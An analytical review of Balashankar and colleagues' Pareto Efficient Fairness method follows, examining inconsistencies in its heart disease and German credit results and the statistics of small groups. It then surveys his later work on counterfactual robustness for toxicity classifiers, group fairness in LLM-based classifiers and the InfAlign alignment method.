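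To remove the first error, Cruz and Hardt gave each model the group-specific thresholds that made it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. They then adjusted the most accurate model's thresholds to reduce the difference in error rates between groups. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, including those trained with Agarwal and colleagues' method. A few fairness methods had beaten ordinary models on test accuracy, and Cruz and Hardt suggest extra computing time may be one reason. PEF's repeated rounds could give it the same advantage.

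Cruz and Hardt's first step, choosing the most accurate threshold for each group, gives every group the best accuracy that the model's scores allow, which is also PEF's aim. However, they did not test PEF, and they measured fairness by equalised odds. A fair test would compare PEF with a plain network that had the same tuning and, where the law permits, a separate threshold for each group. None of the four PEF texts reports such a test or links to code for running it.

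In eight synthetic set-ups, PEF always matched the baseline's overall accuracy. Each competing method was less accurate than the baseline in three set-ups, by up to 6 points, and 2 points more accurate in one. In another set-up, no threshold could predict the outcomes of two of the four groups, so requiring equal accuracy kept all four at chance, while minimising Pareto loss allowed higher accuracy for the other two.

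### The heart disease results changed places

The heart disease task is to predict whether any major blood vessel has narrowed by more than half, using 13 measurements such as chest pain type and blood pressure. In the 2021 manuscript, Balashankar and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the 920 patients into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also added a minimax method.

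| Model | Accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy, 2021 | False positive rate, 2021 | False negative rate, 2021 | Highest accuracy these rates allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.939 | 0.879 | 0.348 | 0.701 | 0.652 |
| Equality penalty | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.381 | 0.684 | 0.619 |
| Adversarial | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.327 | 0.723 | 0.673 |
| Minimax | – | 0.839 | 0.306 | 0.765 | 0.694 |
| PEF | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.266 | 0.690 | 0.734 |

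Between 2019 and 2021, the baseline and PEF swapped accuracies, while the figures for the two competing methods stayed the same to the third decimal. In the manuscript, Balashankar and colleagues neither mention the earlier numbers nor explain the change. They discuss PEF's lead over the baseline and suggest that the baseline overfits to younger men, so the swap isn't just a misprint in one table. Their headline gain of 9.7% is also the average of PEF's relative gains over the four other rows.

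The manuscript's search over settings supports the 2019 order, since overall accuracy was highest without the penalty. If that order is right, PEF is six points less accurate than the baseline, and it gains 1% over the equality penalty and 5% over the adversarial method.

The error rates fit neither order. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of healthy patients the program clears and the share of sick patients it detects. For PEF in 2021, these shares are 73.4% and 31.0%, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.734, whatever the mix of patients. All five published accuracies are higher than their error rates allow. A program that missed 69% of sick patients would also be of little use to a cardiologist.

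The manuscript gives the age cutoff between younger and older patients as 60 in some places and 40 in another. Only 60 fits the group sizes, since a cutoff of 40 would mean that three quarters of these heart patients were 40 or younger.

### The credit results are within a few borrowers of each other

The German credit data cover 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. In the October preprint, the baseline has the highest accuracy at 0.749, followed by PEF at 0.711, the equality penalty at 0.696 and the adversarial method at 0.694. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, 700 of the loans are good and 300 bad, so predicting "good" for every loan gives an accuracy of 0.70. PEF is 1.1 points above that, while the equality penalty and the adversarial method are below it. If the 2019 test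 set was a fifth of the data, as in 2022, PEF's lead over the equality penalty is three borrowers out of 200.

The comparison with 0.70 assumes ordinary accuracy. In the 2022 paper, Balashankar and Lees write that they count one kind of error five times as heavily as the other in their reported accuracy, but they give no formula. If they weighted every bad loan by five, a program that rejected all applicants would have an accuracy of 0.68.

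The group sizes are doubtful here too. Balashankar and Lees list 50 older men, 310 older women, 548 younger men and 92 younger women. But *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 690 men and 310 women in the file as coded. The figure for older women therefore matches the survey's total for all women, and the other three add up to its total for men. All four are probably counts of the file's combined codes for sex and marital status, not of age groups.

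The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists five such codes, including one for single women. If the four counts belong to the other codes, they cover all 1,000 borrowers, so the file contains no single women. Yet the 2022 results include a group of younger single women.

The codes in German credit are unreliable. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that one code covers both single men and divorced, separated or married women, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the file. The same survey advises scepticism about real-world claims based on Adult or German credit, and notes that results on Adult are sensitive to its arbitrary $50,000 threshold. Cruz and Hardt left German credit out of their study because of its age, size and coding errors.

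These problems also affect the credit example, in which the Pareto-based choice left younger women 1.6 points below their best accuracy. Even if all 310 people coded as women were in that group, a fifth of them would be 62 people, and a 1.6-point difference in accuracy among them would be about one person.

### What small groups allow

Each reference accuracy is an estimate, and estimates for small groups vary widely. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90%, chance could easily put its measured accuracy between 81% and 99% on the 45 older women with suspected heart disease, and between about 87% and 93% on the 550 younger men. Taking the highest of several measurements, as Algorithm 1 does, tends to select a value that is too high by chance, especially in the smallest group. The decoupled network for older women was also trained on only about 40 patients, although it has roughly 41,000 weights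 between its hidden layers alone.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyse how limited data affect models, mainly linear ones, that serve two groups. They show that estimation error can make predictions worse for one group and better for the other, even when the overall loss hardly changes, so a designer who picks a point on the frontier may get a different balance between the groups than intended. The gap between the intended and actual points shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. By that rule, other things being equal, the uncertainty from 45 older women is 3.5 times that from 550 younger men. Fallah and colleagues extend part of the analysis to logistic regression but not to neural networks, so this figure is only a rough guide to PEF's experiments.

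Dividing people more finely makes the problem worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides a smaller version of Adult by race, sex, four age bands and whether a person's native country is the US. It reports about 228 subgroups in a training set of 4,522 people, or roughly 20 people per subgroup. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge in the October preprint that estimating reference accuracies may become infeasible as the number of sensitive attributes grows.

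Fallah and colleagues also work out which data to collect. When the groups follow similar patterns, a designer should sample more from groups that matter more to the objective and whose features vary more. When the patterns differ greatly and the designer has no other information about the groups' features, it works better to sample similar numbers from each group. The skewed data PEF targets often fit the second case, so a designer would need to recruit many more older women before relying on any reference accuracy for them.

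## From group accuracy to robustness: Balashankar's later research

After 2019, Balashankar's research moved from fairness towards robustness. A robust model stays accurate on small slices of its data and when its inputs change, for example when a comment mentions a different religion. *Research Statement*, which Balashankar wrote during his doctoral years, presents fairness and robustness as parts of one project, which he calls domain faithful deep learning. The project aims to build experts' knowledge into neural networks, because a network that learns from data alone can pick up accidental patterns and fail on cases the data barely cover.

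He places PEF under the heading "Heterogeneous Contextual Robustness", alongside medication recommendation and toxic comment detection. For medication, experts supply rules that link diagnoses to drugs, and he reports that using these rules in training raised accuracy by 12% on a set of hospital records. For toxic comments, experts supply the knowledge that different groups attract different kinds of abuse. For heart disease, where he applies PEF, the expert chooses how to trade one group's accuracy against another's. That choice is more a value judgement than medical knowledge, so PEF fits the heading less well than the other two.

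Balashankar also sorts his papers by technique. He puts PEF under constrained optimisation, and the medication and toxicity papers under data augmentation, which means adding artificial examples to the training data. He writes that PEF could improve group accuracies by 9.6%. That is close to the heart disease manuscript's headline figure of 9.7%, which is based on the results that changed places between 2019 and 2021. In a CV from the same period, he lists the manuscript as under review at a medical informatics journal. His dblp bibliography, *Ananth Balashankar*, which runs to August 2024, lists no published version.

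### Counterfactuals for toxic comments

Balashankar joined Google's Responsible ML team as a student researcher in September 2019. Alex Beutel, whose adversarial method was one of those compared with PEF in the 2019 experiments, became his second doctoral adviser. Their work on toxic comments is the closest successor to PEF.

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, define robustness as accuracy on each slice of the original data:

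$$A(x) = E\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{Y} = Y) \mid X = x\big],$$

where $X$ is the identity group that a comment mentions and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the prediction is right. Formally this is the group accuracy $f_g$ of the PEF papers. The groups have a different role, though. In the heart disease data they consist of the patients being diagnosed, while here they are the people a comment is about, who may not have written it.

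A counterfactual example is a copy of an input with one attribute changed. If a classifier rates a harmless comment about Christians as harmless, it should do the same when "Muslims" replaces "Christians". Adding such pairs to the training data weakens any accidental link between a group's name and toxicity.

Swapping names is not enough when the name correlates with something else that affects the label. Balashankar and colleagues call this a secondary attribute, and in their work on toxicity it is the comment's intent. A directed comment attacks a person or group, while a descriptive one reports or discusses. Calling the pursuit of transgender rights extreme is directed and toxic, but reporting that others label the activists extremists is descriptive and not toxic. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, marked both as toxic. If most directed comments in the data are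 about women, a model that learns to ignore gender may also learn to ignore intent, which it needs to judge toxicity.

### How RDI works

Their method, RDI (Reweight-Direct-Indirect), fine-tunes an existing language classifier. It first uses sentence templates to generate examples for every combination of identity and intent, 130,721 in all. It then weights the examples according to the original model's mistakes. For a sentence about group $x_0$ with intent $z$ and true label $y$, the weight is

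$$w = \frac{P(Z=z \mid X=x_1,\, Y=y,\, \hat{Y}_{\text{base}} \neq y)}{P(Z=z \mid X=x_0,\, Y=y,\, \hat{Y}_{\text{base}} \neq y)}.$$

Suppose 60% of the non-toxic comments about $x_1$ that the model got wrong were descriptive, compared with 30% of those about $x_0$. A descriptive, non-toxic sentence about $x_0$ then counts double.

The training loss is $\alpha L + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{RDI}}$, where $L$ is cross-entropy on the generated data. The first part of $L_{\text{RDI}}$ penalises any change in the model's score when only the identity changes. The second is meant to reward a change in score when a switch of intent turns a toxic sentence into a harmless one, or the reverse. The printed formula for the second part seems to contain a mistake, because it subtracts the score for the correct label on the rewritten sentence. Maximising this part would therefore lower a score that should rise.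 Subtracting the score for the original label, which is now wrong, would fit the stated purpose.

PEF changes the loss, while RDI changes both the loss and the data. The larger difference is that PEF's penalty compares whole groups' accuracies, while RDI's terms compare the model's scores on pairs of sentences. These scores vary smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can use them directly. But RDI has no reference accuracy and no rule for what to do when one group's gain is another's loss. It tries to remove a cause of the errors but does not control the balance between groups. Neither this comparison nor the one between $A(x)$ and $f_g$ appears in the RDI paper.

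### What the experiments found

The test data come from 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity. Balashankar and colleagues compared RDI with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT model and two models trained on identity counterfactuals. They report AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

RDI improved AUC by 0.52% overall and by 6.98% for comments that mention black people. Gains for comments about men, Jews and Muslims were also statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes a gain of "up to 7%" over existing robustness methods, but the results section gives 1.98–6.98% as the improvement over ordinary BERT. Against the stronger of the two counterfactual methods, the gain for comments about black people was 4.1% on descriptive comments and 3.1% on directed ones. In the *Research Statement*, Balashankar reports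 a 7% improvement for all demographic groups, which the paper does not support.

RDI was better than that stronger rival on descriptive comments throughout, but worse on directed comments about women, LGBT people and disabled people. It therefore does not dominate its rival by PEF's standard, at least if each combination of group and intent counts as a group. Those losses matter in practice because directed comments are the ones that attack people. The split by intent is approximate, since it relies on a second model that identified intent with 94.3% accuracy.

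The same paper applies RDI to working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse notified the patient that her shift would be ending", the answer should be the nurse whether the pronoun is "her" or "his". The secondary attribute is the profession, which should not affect the answer, so Balashankar and colleagues replaced the term that rewards sensitivity to it with one that penalises it. The correlation between gender and predicted profession fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.93 to 0.95. An alternative based on dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) cut the correlation to 0.10 but reduced the F1 score to 0.88. RDI relies on expert knowledge to determine beforehand whether a secondary attribute should affect the answer.

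### Generated counterfactuals

Templates cover only the changes someone thought of. A language model can write more varied counterfactuals, but their correct labels are unknown. For example, changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" probably makes the sentence no longer positive. Paying people to label every variant is expensive.

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier to label counterfactuals (altered sentences). From the original sentence, its label and the altered sentence, it predicts whether the label still holds. In the fullest version, it also uses the main classifier's predictions for both sentences, and the method favours new examples about which the second classifier is uncertain. Of 1,000 counterfactuals, people labelled 100 and the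 second classifier labelled the other 900.

The main classifier, trained on the result, was about as accurate on held-out counterfactuals as one trained on 1,000 human labels. Balashankar and colleagues report that robustness improved by 18–20% on movie-review sentiment and on recognising duplicate questions, and that errors fell by 14–21% on six sets of reviews from outside the training data. Their table implies larger reductions in error, of 22–36% across the six sets. For example, the error rate fell from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp reviews and from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon reviews. Copying the original label to each counterfactual instead slightly increased the errors on every set.

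The gains were much smaller for kinds of change that neither classifier was trained on. When Balashankar and colleagues left one type at a time out of the training data, such as negation or reordering, the error rate on that type was between 5% and 13%, versus about 2% when it was included. The data in this paper is divided by type of edit, and demographic groups appear only in a warning that generated text may attach negative sentiment to an identity term.

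### A return to equality between groups

Balashankar's research returned to group fairness in 2024, this time using the kind of equality measure that PEF was meant to replace. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024), which Balashankar co-wrote with five others, studied toxicity classifiers built on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The first version, from June 2024, was titled *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions*.

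They tested two kinds of classifier. The prompt-based classifier compares the probabilities the language model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a comment is toxic. The embedding-based classifier is a simple logistic regression trained on the model's internal activations for the same prompt. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for comments about one group divided by the rate for comments about the corresponding majority group. A ratio of 1 means the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about both groups equally often.

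| Comments about | Prompt-based | Embedding-based |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |

In the first two rows, the majority group is Christians. If the prompt-based classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless comments about Christians, it would wrongly flag about 19% of those about Muslims. The embedding-based classifier performed better overall but had wider gaps in both directions.

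Atwood and colleagues then compared three kinds of remedy. The simplest adds a request to be fair to the prompt, in general terms or naming religion or the group itself. The second, in-processing, trains the classifier with the loss

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the scores of harmless comments about a group differ from those about the majority. The third, post-processing, leaves the classifier alone and trains a small additional model to correct its scores.

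Asking for fairness in the prompt had little effect, and the false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% above the rate for Christians. A prompt applies to one comment at a time, whereas the gap is measured across thousands. In-processing gave the best trade-off for the embedding-based classifier. Post-processing also worked for the prompt-based classifier, and a correction trained on the smaller version of PaLM 2 still improved fairness on the larger version, though with a greater loss of performance. The tests cover a single data set and model family, and the language-model classifiers performed worse than existing, cheaper ones. Atwood and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

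The loss has the same outline as PEF's, which is a common design, but the 2024 penalty compares groups with each other rather than with their own best performance. It therefore also falls if the classifier makes more mistakes about Christians, and only the cross-entropy term discourages this levelling down. The "Pareto frontiers" in the paper plot overall performance against fairness, a choice of axes that Balashankar and colleagues had argued against in 2019.

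Balashankar also co-wrote several papers in 2023 and 2024 on finding inputs that fool safety classifiers and on making those classifiers more robust.

### InfAlign and the link to PEF

His more recent work is on training language models. Developers usually adjust a model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scores its responses. They judge success by how often one response from the new model beats one from the old. But a deployed system may generate several responses and show only the best, so developers train the model for a different task from the one it will perform.

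Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, change the reward to match the way the system will select its output. They first replace the raw reward $r$ with a calibrated one. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ this is

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big),$$

where $z$ is a response that the reference model, the model before this training, gives to the same prompt. A response that beats 90 of 100 reference responses gets 0.90, whatever its raw score. If the system will pick the best of four responses, they then train on $e^{10C}$, which grows so steeply that excellent responses count far more than decent ones. On summarising Reddit posts, this achieved a best-of-four win rate up to 8% higher than the best competing method. A larger language model acted as judge, and it agreed with human preferences about three times in four.

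None of these four papers, from RDI to InfAlign, cites the PEF papers or uses the Pareto loss. They are linked to PEF by a common theme, which is that an average over all cases can hide failures on some of them. InfAlign also resembles PEF in replacing a raw score with a relative one, so that results on a hard group or prompt do not look bad merely because it is hard. Balashankar and colleagues do not draw this comparison. But InfAlign measures against the ordinary output of an earlier model, which training is supposed to beat, while PEF measures against the best result found so far. InfAlign also has no demographic groups and no term for evenness between prompts.

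According to his homepage, Balashankar is a Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, in the generative AI safety and alignment team in New York. He has contributed to the post-training of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Google Research's page of his publications has one entry for 2026, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, which he wrote with several dozen others. It discusses how AI agents could respect the norms of the setting in which they handle information. It draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which he had used to analyse privacy policies during his doctoral years.
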